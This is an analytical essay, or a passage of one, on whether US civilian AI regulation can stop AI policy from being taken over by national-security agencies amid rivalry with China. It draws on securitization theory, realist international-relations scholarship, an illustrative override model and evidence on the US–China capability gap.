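# Can Domestic AI Regulation Forestall Securitization Amid US–China Rivalry?

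## What would it mean for civilian rules to forestall the securitization of AI?

Securitizing AI means persuading people that it threatens survival and justifies exceptional measures, so that AI policy moves out of ordinary politics. Some advocates of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, argue that if the United States adopts civilian regulation now, security agencies will have less reason and less room to take over AI policy later. Civilian regulation consists of public rules made under ordinary law, which non-military agencies apply and which companies and citizens can challenge in court. Realists doubt that such rules would prevent securitization. Realism is a family of theories in international relations which hold that states must put their own security and power first because no authority stands above them. Realists therefore expect civilian rules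 to last only until national leaders come to believe that AI decides which country dominates militarily and economically, and that China might be that country.

The United States has few civilian rules that might forestall the securitization of AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that California and New York require developers of frontier models, those among the most capable at release, to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. Congress has passed no equivalent law, and in 2026 federal officials intervened in model releases without one. People on all sides of the argument use "securitization" for anything from a speech about China to the seizure of a company, so it is hard to say whether a rule could forestall it without first settling on one meaning.

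### How an issue becomes a security issue

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver recalls that in the mid-1980s people used the concept of security far more than they examined it. He responded, with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by treating security as something people do with words. E-International Relations' textbook introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, repeats their comparison with making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act.

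*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out securitization theory. A speaker presents something as a danger to the survival of a valued object, usually the nation, and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures that go beyond normal politics. For example, a defense secretary might tell Congress that a Chinese lead in AI would leave the country unable to defend itself, and ask for the exceptional power to requisition data centers.

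So far this is only a securitizing move. According to a second E-International Relations article, it becomes securitization when the audience accepts it. If Congress votes the request down, the issue stays in ordinary politics, however alarming the speech was. If Congress agrees, securitization has happened even if the secretary was wrong about the danger, because the theory defines securitization by acceptance, not by whether the claim is true.

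The audience is the weakest part of this account. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* objects that the 1998 version assumes a receptive audience that can only give or refuse consent. In AI policy, there may be no visible audience at all. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that President Trump took control of the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. If so, nobody asked Congress or the voters to accept anything. It seems more useful to treat the officials who signed off and the company executives who went along when they might have sued as a small audience than to conclude that no securitization took place. Regulation can enlarge that audience by requiring officials to give their reasons to a legislature or a judge.

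Writers on AI policy often use the word more loosely. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (Leicht, March 2025) treats securitization as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project toward one end and the internet toward the other. AI moves toward the Manhattan Project end whenever decisions about its development or use pass from civilian and commercial circles to the national security apparatus. This definition concerns who decides, while the 1998 theory concerns how they came to decide and on what grounds, so AI can move toward securitization in Leicht's sense without being securitized in the 1998 sense. For example, an intelligence agency could test AI models for years under an ordinary statute, overseen by courts and congressional committees, without anyone suspending the normal rules.

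### Threat language and risk language

A government can also treat AI as one security risk among others and manage it like the rest. In a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how American institutions talk about AI. They collected twenty-five "speech acts": government documents, statements by technical and scientific organizations, and press articles. They then sorted passages under thirty codes and counted them.

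Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two vocabularies in the twenty-five texts. Threat-based language identifies an adversary or a direct danger to survival, calls for urgent action, and justifies secrecy and freedom from the usual constraints. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and justifies precautions, safety margins and permanent oversight. Two of the texts read instead like ordinary politics, in which people trade one good off against another. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count both threat-based and risk-based language as forms of securitization. Under the stricter 1998 definition, only threat-based language qualifies, because taking precautions doesn't require anyone to break the normal rules.

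Two official documents show the sharpest contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounted for 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" for 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the study counted 696 references to China. Across all twenty-five texts, the "regulation" code coincided with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, which explains only part of the gap between those two counts.

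This is decent evidence that regulation is associated with the language of risk, but weaker evidence about why. A national security commission will talk about adversaries whatever its members think of AI, and the study describes its suggestion that the party in power also matters as inconclusive. Word counts also record only what speakers said, not whether any audience agreed.

The distinction between risk and threat language is awkward for safety advocates, because those who campaign for civilian regulation in threat language may be making the securitizing move that the regulation was supposed to forestall. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat language, with humanity rather than the nation under threat. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and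 Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, argues that the more the heads of AI companies describe their product as close to a weapon, the better they make the case for exceptional state authority over it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, also warned of existential risk, but its statements asked for research and a prudent system of governance, and the two researchers class them as risk language.

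### Degrees of state control

How much control the state has over AI is separate from how it gained that control. Reporting duties are a light form of control. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to implement this. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The bureau abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order.

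Conditional release is much more restrictive because the developer needs the government's agreement before it can offer a model, or before it can offer it to everyone. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, which its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for the public. Priority access puts the state ahead of other users. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel through which developers can let federal agencies examine and use a model before its release. The Cairo Review describes this arrangement as state access without formal state control.

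On ownership, the government has not taken over any leading AI developer. The nearest precedent is the stake it took in the chipmaker Intel, and holding shares is far from running a company. But in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) urged Congress to reject the idea and to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers.

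Soft nationalization means growing government control over AI companies that remain privately owned. According to the Cairo Review, this is already under way in the United States, while outright nationalization is not close. It predicts that the labs will end up resembling defense contractors, with private shareholders, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. China shows how little ownership may matter. Beijing can steer a lab through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize one.

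Reporting duties are hard to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard those in the 2023 order as normal politics, similar to the duties drug and aircraft makers already have. They would expect securitization to come first only if the government wanted to register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. The Cairo Review treats the same duties as a step toward soft nationalization, because they accustomed everyone to the idea that the state has an exceptional claim to see inside AI companies. Both readings have some merit, since the order imposed a modest civilian duty under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defense. Some conservatives objected to the duty because it relied on a security statute. Whether securitization has happened therefore depends on the amount of control, the law that authorizes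 it and who can contest it.

### Preventing, delaying and limiting

Forestalling securitization can mean preventing it, delaying it, or limiting the form it takes. A rule that fails to prevent securitization can still limit its form.

Imagine that Congress passes a Model Testing Act in 2027. Developers must submit every frontier model to a civilian office for testing before release. In an emergency the president may order a model withheld, but the order lapses after ninety days unless Congress renews it. The civilian office keeps its access to the model while the order is in force, and the developer can challenge the order in court. In 2029 the intelligence agencies report that China is close to building a model that could shut down the American power grid. The president tells Congress that the country's survival is at stake. Congressional leaders agree, and within a week the president has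 suspended the Act's release procedure, taken the best American model off the market and handed it to the military.

The Act has failed to prevent securitization, since a speaker named a threat to survival, an audience accepted it and exceptional measures followed. The Act didn't delay securitization either. But the civilian testers still have their access, and in the second month they find that the model is less reliable than the military planners had assumed. On the ninetieth day Congress renews the order only for the model's hacking abilities, and the developer gets its hospital and business customers back. The state has taken control of less, and for a shorter time, than it would have without the Act.

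The president overrode the release procedure. An override is a decision by national leaders to suspend, bypass or repeal a civilian rule for security reasons. This one affected part of the Act and left the rest in force. If the president had also ignored the ninety-day deadline, and neither Congress nor a judge had intervened, the Act would have failed as a limit too.

Limiting securitization is the most modest of these aims and the hardest to check, because it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the rules. An advocate could describe almost any outcome as limited after the fact, so the claim is meaningful only if advocates specify beforehand what is supposed to survive, such as a deadline, a civilian with access or a right to sue. Delay has a different weakness, since its value depends entirely on how people use the time.

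Advocates can shift quickly between these aims. In March 2025, Leicht argued that securitization was not inevitable because private money was funding progress, competition among American labs was working, and Trump's coalition had little appetite for expensive government control. He allowed that an external shock could outweigh all of this. He hoped for a coalition that would keep AI "commercial-first for a bit longer", which would mean delay and perhaps prevention. By the summer of 2026, he had dropped prevention as a goal. In *Locked Down*, he wrote that securitization "will happen" and argued for many small measures to spread the resulting power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies.

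### The argument for acting early

Put as premises, the case for civilian regulation as a defense against securitization runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI will draw in the state.
2. If civilian institutions are not ready, security agencies will fill the gap.
3. Civilian institutions built earlier keep some authority once the state steps in.
4. They keep it even when leaders think AI will decide the contest with China.

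Winter and Bullock hold a mild form of the first premise, that a transformative technology with military uses will inevitably require some government oversight. They point out that hardly anyone would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market. Leicht goes further, arguing that states guard their monopoly on violence, that frontier models threaten it, and that AI is easier to lock down than encryption was because it depends on centralized infrastructure and the government's goodwill. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), adds that current law already looks adequate for a takeover and that informal steering can grow as such systems come nearer. The best counterexamples are consumer electronics and the internet, which, as Leicht noted in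 2025, stayed mostly in private hands despite their strategic importance. They count against the prediction of a full takeover but do little to weaken the mild form, which the events of 2026 have more or less confirmed.

Leicht's *Locked Down* proposes a mechanism for the second premise. Once officials classify the important information about a model, outsiders can no longer audit decisions about it, and intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities to make those decisions. Each decision they make then strengthens their claim to make the next. Leicht therefore wants civilian agencies involved before the secrecy sets in. Winter and Bullock argue that a government that knows little about AI when an emergency arrives will resort to blunt measures that a better-informed one could avoid. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*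 also calls for clear rules from Congress to replace volatile, ad hoc decisions by the executive.

The premise may be slightly too narrow about who fills the gap. It would be more accurate to say that the executive does, with security agencies close by. By Leicht's own account, one of the officials behind the administration's 2026 measures was the Treasury secretary, whom small banks had alarmed about cyberattacks.

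There is less evidence that early institutions keep their authority. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes tend to last, and that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a president in a hurry could not quickly reproduce what an existing agency has. Leicht's example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, which seemed close to being shut down until the administration revived it because it was good at its work. He also thinks that independent evaluators who test models better than the National Security Agency does would undercut the claim that only the government has the expertise. The reporting rule that disappeared along with Biden's order is a counterexample, but it rested only on an executive order, so its loss may be a stronger argument for passing statutes than against building institutions.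 Leicht wants Congress to move fast even if the legislation is somewhat worse, since late legislation tends to hand power to the executive. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The drawback is that capacity is useful to whoever holds it. Bullock (2026), in a shorter piece on the same proposal, concedes that to a libertarian it may look like giving the government a new tool and promising that agencies won't invent reasons to use it. He and Winter even count it as a merit of their plan that a better-prepared government would do a better job of running a crash AI project, if it ever launched the one forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. That may well be true, but it is an argument for a more competent takeover and gives no reason to think that civilian rules would restrain one.

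The fourth premise is the one in dispute, and even the advocates who come closest to it in print stop short of defending it. Leicht admits that none of his proposals is "government-proof under the most adversarial circumstances", and relies instead on the observation that many officials would rather not run AI policy. That is a fair point about reluctant officials, but the premise concerns officials who are no longer reluctant because they have come to believe that whichever country leads in AI will dominate the other. Realists say that such people will override whatever stands in their way. If that is right, civilian rules will give way in the very situation they were written for, even if the other three premises are true. Advocates who promise to prevent securitization need leaders who hold this belief about China to leave the rules alone, while those who promise only to limit it need some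 part of the rules to survive the override, such as a deadline, a role for the courts or a civilian tester's access.

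## Why would rivalry with China override domestic rules?

Realists expect American leaders to override civilian AI rules because of their country's position in the world, whatever they think of the rules. Most of the texts behind this argument predate frontier models by decades, so applying them to AI takes some interpretation, and some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

### Anarchy, uncertainty and fear

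A state under attack has no police to call. Realists call this condition anarchy, and they think it forces each state to look after itself. Waltz, the political scientist who gave structural realism its standard form, describes international politics as a "self-help arena". He thinks nuclear weapons changed how states protect themselves more than anything else in modern history, and perhaps in all of history, but didn't end anarchy. If he is right, AI shouldn't end it either. A powerful model would give a state a new way to defend itself, but the state would still have nobody else to depend on. An American testing law wouldn't change this, because it would bind companies in California but not a lab in Hangzhou.

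Anarchy would matter less if governments could know each other's intentions, but Mearsheimer (2010) holds that they can never be certain of them. He was responding to an Australian defense white paper, which had suggested that China could reassure its neighbors by carefully explaining its military modernization. He thinks no explanation could do this, because a government cannot reliably tell a power that is satisfied with the status quo from one that wants to overturn it.

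Mearsheimer bases his theory of offensive realism on this. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, he lists its five assumptions: states are the main actors and have no authority above them, all have some means of attack, none can be sure what the others intend, all want to survive, and they reason tolerably well about how to do so. He concludes that a great power will try to dominate its own region and stop any rival from dominating another. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center applies the point about intentions to the United States and China, predicting a fierce, unavoidable competition in which each strengthens its forces because it can't be confident that the other is peaceful.

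Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how two countries can end up in such a competition even if neither wants it. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast. Jervis analyzes the dilemma with two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters eat best if they all stay at their posts and catch a stag, but one who leaves to chase a rabbit gets the rabbit and spoils the hunt for the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by cheating a cooperative partner than by cooperating. The table below applies his rankings of the outcomes to AI. "Restraint" means keeping safety rules that slow development, and "racing" means dropping them.

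| Outcome for country A | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both show restraint | 1st choice | 2nd choice |
| A races, B shows restraint | 2nd choice | 1st choice |
| A and B both race | 3rd choice | 3rd choice |
| A shows restraint, B races | 4th choice | 4th choice |

In both games, a state does worst when it shows restraint while its rival races. Jervis thinks fear of this outcome is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. This fear grows with the harm a state would suffer if its rival cheated. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but has to act at the first ambiguous sign if one surprise could destroy it.

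His example is the American debate over whether to rush developing the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People disagree about AI today in much the same way. An official who thinks a six-month Chinese lead would mean some lost sales can accept a ninety-day testing period, but one who thinks it would let China switch off American weapons probably can't.

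### How foreign danger reshapes domestic institutions

The argument so far explains why countries compete, but not why their own laws should give way. *The second image reversed* (Gourevitch, 1978) provides part of the explanation. The title refers to Waltz's three "images", or types of explanation for war: human nature, the internal make-up of states, and the international system. Scholars who used the second image treated domestic institutions as the explanation for foreign policy. Gourevitch asked how far the international system explains those institutions.

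He compares war to a market that rewards some forms of organization and punishes others. The classic illustration is England and Prussia. The English Channel made invasion unlikely, so England could rely on a navy, which is hard to use against one's own population, and constitutional government had room to develop. Prussia sat on a flat plain among strong neighbors. In the seventeenth century its ruler, the Great Elector, persuaded the Estates, the assembly that represented the nobility and other orders, to let him form a standing army with its own funding and no supervision by a representative body. The Estates had the power to refuse him, and they gave it up because the danger was real enough to convince them. Realists expect Congress to do something similar.

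Gourevitch also explains why foreign danger tends to favor the executive. Political thinkers since Machiavelli and Bodin have held that defending a country takes speed, secrecy and undisputed authority, which assemblies mostly lack. Some American isolationists opposed foreign entanglements because they expected each one to shift power toward the presidency. A civilian AI law is slow and public almost by design, since it gives companies time to object and courts time to rule, but an official in a hurry would see the delay and openness as defects.

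Tilly (1985) goes further in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, claiming that war created the modern state. European rulers fought to hold off their rivals, and to pay for it they built tax offices, sought lenders and disarmed competitors at home, mostly without foreseeing that this would produce a national state. The Tudors tore down the fortresses of the great English lords and broke up their private armies. Richelieu began doing the same in France in the 1620s.

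Those lords somewhat resemble today's AI companies. Kings couldn't fight without the lords' soldiers, yet the lords were also possible rivals. Rulers often secured the lords' cooperation with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury until they no longer needed it. A government that needs AI companies' models and fears the companies' independence might well do the same with contracts and privileged access, which would look more like soft nationalization than seizure.

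In Tilly's history, popular resistance also forced rulers to accept limits on their power in exchange for the resources they took for war. War therefore produced some of the legal protections that realists expect it to remove. Tilly admits that his essay brings "no evidence worthy of the name", and the changes he describes took centuries, while the argument about AI concerns what a president might do within a week. Together, Gourevitch and Tilly make it plausible that a long rivalry would gradually reshape American institutions, but they offer less support for the claim that any given statute will be overridden in any given crisis.

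### Why mixed uses make the fear worse

Jervis wrote about navies and missiles, while AI companies mostly sell products to offices and programmers. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, Kot (2025) argues that the mixture of civilian and military uses can make rivals more fearful. Kot's central concept is distinguishability, meaning how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. When it is low, a government can't be confident that a rival's peaceful-looking project is peaceful, so it takes precautions that the rival finds threatening.

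Other scholars had traced this ambiguity to the technology itself. Kot adds two sources in how a country organizes its economy. One is how far the state controls private companies, because more control makes it harder for a company to refuse to hand its technology to the army. The other is how closely the civilian and military industries are connected, because closer connections make it more likely that a civilian advance will have a military use. The same AI chip is therefore more alarming in some countries than in others.

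Kot tests this on American export controls. From the 1990s, the United States approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help its military. The policy depended on telling the two apart. This became harder as Xi Jinping drew companies, research and the armed forces closer together for the sake of national security. On October 7, 2022, American officials stopped relying on the distinction for the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and restricted sales of both to China as a whole. The Commerce Department said that China's military had used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen insisted that the controls were not meant to hold back China's economy, but several analysts thought they would. In a sense both sides were right, because controls that don't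 distinguish between military and civilian buyers affect both.

The thesis is good evidence that low distinguishability can turn a narrow security policy into a sweeping one. But it rests on a single case, as Kot acknowledges, and that case concerns trade with a rival. The controls cost American companies sales but did not require removing any domestic safety rule. Kot also prefers defensive realism to Mearsheimer's version. Defensive realists hold that states want security more than dominance, and that seeking power can backfire if it makes others arm themselves. On this view, rivalry can ease when governments find credible ways to signal restraint.

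Kot's case study examines how Americans see China, but the same reasoning ought to apply in reverse. If Washington draws its AI companies into the defense establishment, Chinese officials will find it harder to believe that any American model is a civilian product. Civilian agencies that regulate labs in public and keep them at some distance from the military would make American intentions a little easier for China to judge, which would give a realist a reason to keep the agencies. Mearsheimer would presumably reply that a later president could abolish them, so Beijing would be foolish to take much comfort from them.

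### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then rapidly improve itself to superintelligence, far beyond human ability. He argued that whoever controlled such a system would have a military advantage that even a nuclear deterrent couldn't offset, and that no government that understood this would leave it to a start-up. He therefore expected the United States to have some form of government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he called "the Project".

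China is central to Aschenbrenner's essay. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal an automated AI researcher just before the rapid improvement began. He also argued that safety depended on the size of the American lead. A lead of a year or two would let the country spend, say, an extra six months making superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or two would leave almost no room for caution. Safety advocates usually want rules that slow the race, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to speed up first so that it could slow down later to work on safety.

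The forecast did not look strong at first. In early 2025, Leicht saw no sign that the Defense Department was hiring leading AI researchers or buying chips on a large scale. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, even though the announcement was an obvious chance to boast of a military triumph. Leicht also thought China's Communist Party was treating AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

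The events of 2026 fit Aschenbrenner's forecast better. The security state has become involved, as he said it would, through the restriction on Fable 5 and the channel for examining models before release. But there is still no Project, since nothing so far looks like a single national effort to build superintelligence. The labs' private ownership alone doesn't refute him, because he thought the Project might be a joint venture or a set of defense contracts. His deadline is still one to two years away.

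Even the part of Aschenbrenner's prediction that came true is weak evidence for the realist mechanism. He expected rivalry with China to bring the government in. But in Leicht's later account, small banks alarmed the Treasury secretary, and bankers would worry about criminals with capable AI models even if China had no AI industry. Powerful AI did draw in the state, but fear of losing to a rival may have played a smaller part than he predicted.

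### An illustrative model of the override

A simple model helps to show which beliefs the realist argument depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that leaders override a civilian rule when

Δp × V > K

V is the value leaders place on prevailing over China. Δp is how much they expect overriding the rule to raise their chance of prevailing. K is the damage they expect the override to do them at home, such as a lost court case, a revolt in Congress or angry voters. All three stand for what leaders believe, which may be wrong.

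Suppose a law delays the release of new models, K is 5, and Δp is 0.02, meaning leaders expect dropping the law to raise their chance of prevailing by two percentage points. If V is 100, the expected gain is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is less than 5, so leaders keep the law. If V is 1,000, the expected gain is 20, so they drop it. The threshold is V = K/Δp, or 250. The law and the strength of its defenders are the same in both cases, but leaders in the second believe more is at stake.

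This is the realist argument in its simplest form. If V can grow without limit, and leaders expect the override to gain them something, the left side of the inequality will eventually exceed any fixed K. But if Δp is zero, the left side is zero however large V becomes, and the law stands as long as K is positive. Even a leader who believed that civilization depended on beating China would have no reason to suspend a rule that didn't slow the country down.

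Even a nearly harmless rule can be overridden. If V is 1,000,000, a Δp of only 0.00001 gives an expected gain of 10, which is enough to override the law. Leaders can seldom be sure that a rule doesn't reduce the chance of prevailing at all, so an advocate for the rule is in a much stronger position if Δp is negative, meaning that the override itself makes prevailing less likely. Military control might do that by damaging the private investment and competition that Leicht praised in 2025. He also observed that China was quickly catching up with many American capabilities that the military runs, while commercially developed American AI still seemed to be ahead.

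The same crisis can also lead leaders to drop some rules and keep others, so we can't assume it would sweep away regulation as a whole. Suppose that V is 1,000 and that K is 5 for both the release delay and a duty to report test results. Leaders expect the delay to lower their chance of winning by two percentage points and the reporting duty to lower it by a tenth of a point. Dropping the delay is then worth 20 to them, which is more than K, so they drop it. Dropping the reporting duty is worth only 1, so they keep it.

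The model leaves out two important complications, one that makes an override more likely and one that makes it less likely. First, K can fall as V rises. The Prussian Estates gave in because they shared their ruler's fear, and a frightened Congress might penalize a president very little for suspending a law. If K drops from 5 to 1, the tipping point falls from 250 to 50, and the leader overrides the release delay even at the original V of 100. Second, China can respond. If an American override prompts China to drop rules of its own, the expected two-point gain may disappear, and both countries would have less safe AI. A leader who foresees this will put Δp lower, unless she assumes that China will race whatever she does.

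### Objections from within realism

Neoclassical realists agree with other realists that a country's relative power is the main influence on its foreign policy, but they argue that pressure from abroad affects policy only through leaders' perceptions and domestic institutions. Kot points out that institutions may exaggerate, underestimate or misread a foreign threat. Two countries in the same position could therefore assign very different values to V, and a rule that forces officials to show their evidence to a skeptical committee might change the value they act on.

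Gourevitch sets a similar limit on his own thesis. He calls the international system "underdetermining" because, short of military occupation, it leaves a country some choice about how to respond. Prussia and Poland were similarly exposed to invasion, but Prussia built a military monarchy while Poland kept the liberum veto, which let a single member of parliament block legislation. Domestic politics explains the difference, so foreign danger doesn't automatically override inconvenient rules.

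A realist would point out that Poland's veto survived the pressure, but Prussia, Austria and Russia went on to partition the country. Mearsheimer's followers could accept the neoclassical realists' account of how domestic politics filters outside pressure and still answer that a country which filters out a real threat will suffer for it. But that answer is advice about what leaders should do rather than a prediction of what they will do, and the advice is good only if the threat is as large as realists say.

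The realist argument seems to me weakest, even on its own terms, in assuming that the threat from China is large enough to override domestic rules. The United States has two oceans, weak neighbors and a large nuclear arsenal, so its position is much more like England's than Poland's. Jervis writes that Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent after the Napoleonic Wars because it had time to stop an aggressor after the aggressor's aims became clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and lacked that time, so it tried to police its neighbors' politics. Jervis also argues that states behave as if they were safer when pressing domestic needs make an arms race expensive. By this reasoning, the United States should be among the last countries to panic.

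Realists reply that AI could take this safety away. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent, oceans and missiles would no longer give the United States time to respond, and it would be in Austria's position. If he is wrong, the United States could survive a Chinese lead, though it would suffer harm, and American leaders could keep their rules while they watched what China did. Much of the disagreement among realists about AI depends on whether he is right, which is a technical and military question that theories of international relations can't settle.

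Gourevitch also warns against relying on institutions alone. Some scholars credited America's turn to free trade after the Second World War to a shift of power from Congress to the president. He doubted this, because many American businesses had come to want free trade by then, and Congress might have voted for it anyway. In his view, institutions mattered when they helped one set of interests prevail over another. By the same reasoning, much of a civilian AI law's K would come from the companies, officials and voters who would lose something if the law were set aside.

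### Does predicting securitization help to cause it?

Critics outside realism object that predicting securitization may bring it about. Leicht points out that several of the people who call securitization inevitable would gain from it. Established AI developers could use close ties with the government to shut out newcomers. Companies that sell AI to the military would win contracts. Safety advocates found little Republican support for regulating AI as a commercial product, but might find more for making it reliable as a strategic weapon. Others predict securitization simply to say that AI will be very important.

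None of this makes the prediction false. But Leicht thinks that once influential people treat securitization as settled, researchers and campaigners rewrite their proposals to suit it, funders follow, and people stop asking whether it is a good idea. In the model, such talk raises leaders' estimate of V. It also lowers K, because those who might have resisted an override are preparing for one instead.

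Jervis gives an example of how a forecast can narrow the options. A 1903 British army memorandum dealt with railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and he favored building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Aschenbrenner gave a pause in AI development only slightly more attention, writing that pauses "are clearly not the way".

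The historical evidence for this objection comes from the political scientist Nathan Sears (2023), who studied how the great powers responded to dangers that might threaten all of humanity, including atomic weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear winter and climate change. In each case, some people presented the danger as a threat to the whole species that called for mutual restraint. Securitization theorists call this macrosecuritization, because what is to be protected is larger than a nation. Where leaders instead saw a threat to their own nation's survival, they tended to compete, and the common danger went unaddressed or grew.

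The attempt to control atomic energy after 1945 is the clearest failure. The United States proposed international control, and scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for it, but each superpower came to fear falling behind more than it feared the weapons themselves. Sears also found partial successes, including efforts to protect the ozone layer, control biological weapons and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, his cases suggest that presenting AI development as a race with China makes it harder to treat AI itself as the danger, and so harder to agree with China on limits.

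It is unclear from these cases how much the framing contributed to the different outcomes. An atomic monopoly would have been a huge advantage, whereas no country expected a comparable advantage from making ozone-depleting chemicals. Perhaps leaders described the bomb as a matter of national survival because it was one, and those same stakes wrecked cooperation. The concept is also somewhat circular, since Sears counts a macrosecuritization as a failure only if states did too little to reduce the danger.

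Realists give a broader answer, that governments recognize sources of power on their own. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that states will want control of artificial general intelligence once they recognize it as a route to power, and that security officials will probably see this before politicians do. It notes that the American government tried to control nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography when their importance became clear. The government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and somewhat slowed that of missiles, but failed with cryptography. Likewise, the superpowers cooperated against nuclear proliferation because it was in both their interests to keep other countries from getting the weapons.

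This answer works fairly well against the idea that better rhetoric could prevent securitization. It also fits the events of 2026, at least in that officials seem to have reacted to what AI models could do. It works less well against the claim that beliefs affect when the state steps in and how far it goes, because governments can race hard against a rival that is barely competing. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany's bomb program had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans believed in a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

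Tilly gives a less innocent reason for such mistakes. He compares governments to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it, and says that governments often stimulate or even invent threats of war. Gourevitch's example is the use of rivalry with the Soviet Union to justify purging leftists from American unions, universities and government in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The rivalry was real, but it didn't make the purges necessary.

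Realists can accept all of this and still maintain that no state can end the cycle just by choosing to. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes everyone more likely to chase the rabbit, but staying silent doesn't help if the others already have doubts. An American president who stopped talking about a race would still have to guess what Beijing intended. The self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore more an account of how the security dilemma gets worse than an alternative to it.

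Nearly all of this argument, on both sides, concerns how much is at stake in the rivalry. Aschenbrenner may convince readers that V is enormous, and Leicht may convince them that it has been exaggerated, but neither shows whether a particular rule would slow the United States down. An official could fully agree with Mearsheimer about China and still leave a testing law in place if she thought American companies would develop AI just as fast under it.

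## Does regulating AI cost the United States ground against China?

How much dropping a rule would raise the United States' chance of prevailing over China (Δp in the override model) depends on the rule. A rule that only requires companies to send an email every few months can't matter much, while one that delayed every new model by a year might erase the country's whole lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the fullest case that dropping safety rules would gain a country very little. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than any reduction in risk a rule might bring. He accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, then asks whether deregulation would deliver the lasting lead, faster progress and safer country that its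 supporters promise.

### Would the lead last?

If a lead disappears within months, a country that scraps its rules to get one gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Abiri takes his main evidence against a durable lead from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, which Abiri rounds to a fall "from nine to two percent." During 2024 the gap also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

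All this happened while the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and nearly twelve times its private investment in AI. Abiri argues this happened because AI spreads like other software. Researchers change employers and take their know-how with them, developers publish models for anyone to download, and the same performance gets cheaper every year. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after spending about $6 million on training, though its full development costs were probably much higher.

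Chatbot Arena rates models on the same kind of scale as chess players. With ratings around 1,300, roughly where the top models stood in that period, a 9.3% lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about two times in three. With a 1.7% lead, they prefer it about 53 times in 100. So by early 2025 ordinary users could barely tell the best Chinese model from the best American one. This small gap is weak evidence about skill at breaking into computer networks, which few voters test. The narrowing on MMLU is even less informative, because the top models were getting close to the maximum score, where gaps shrink regardless of the models' real abilities.

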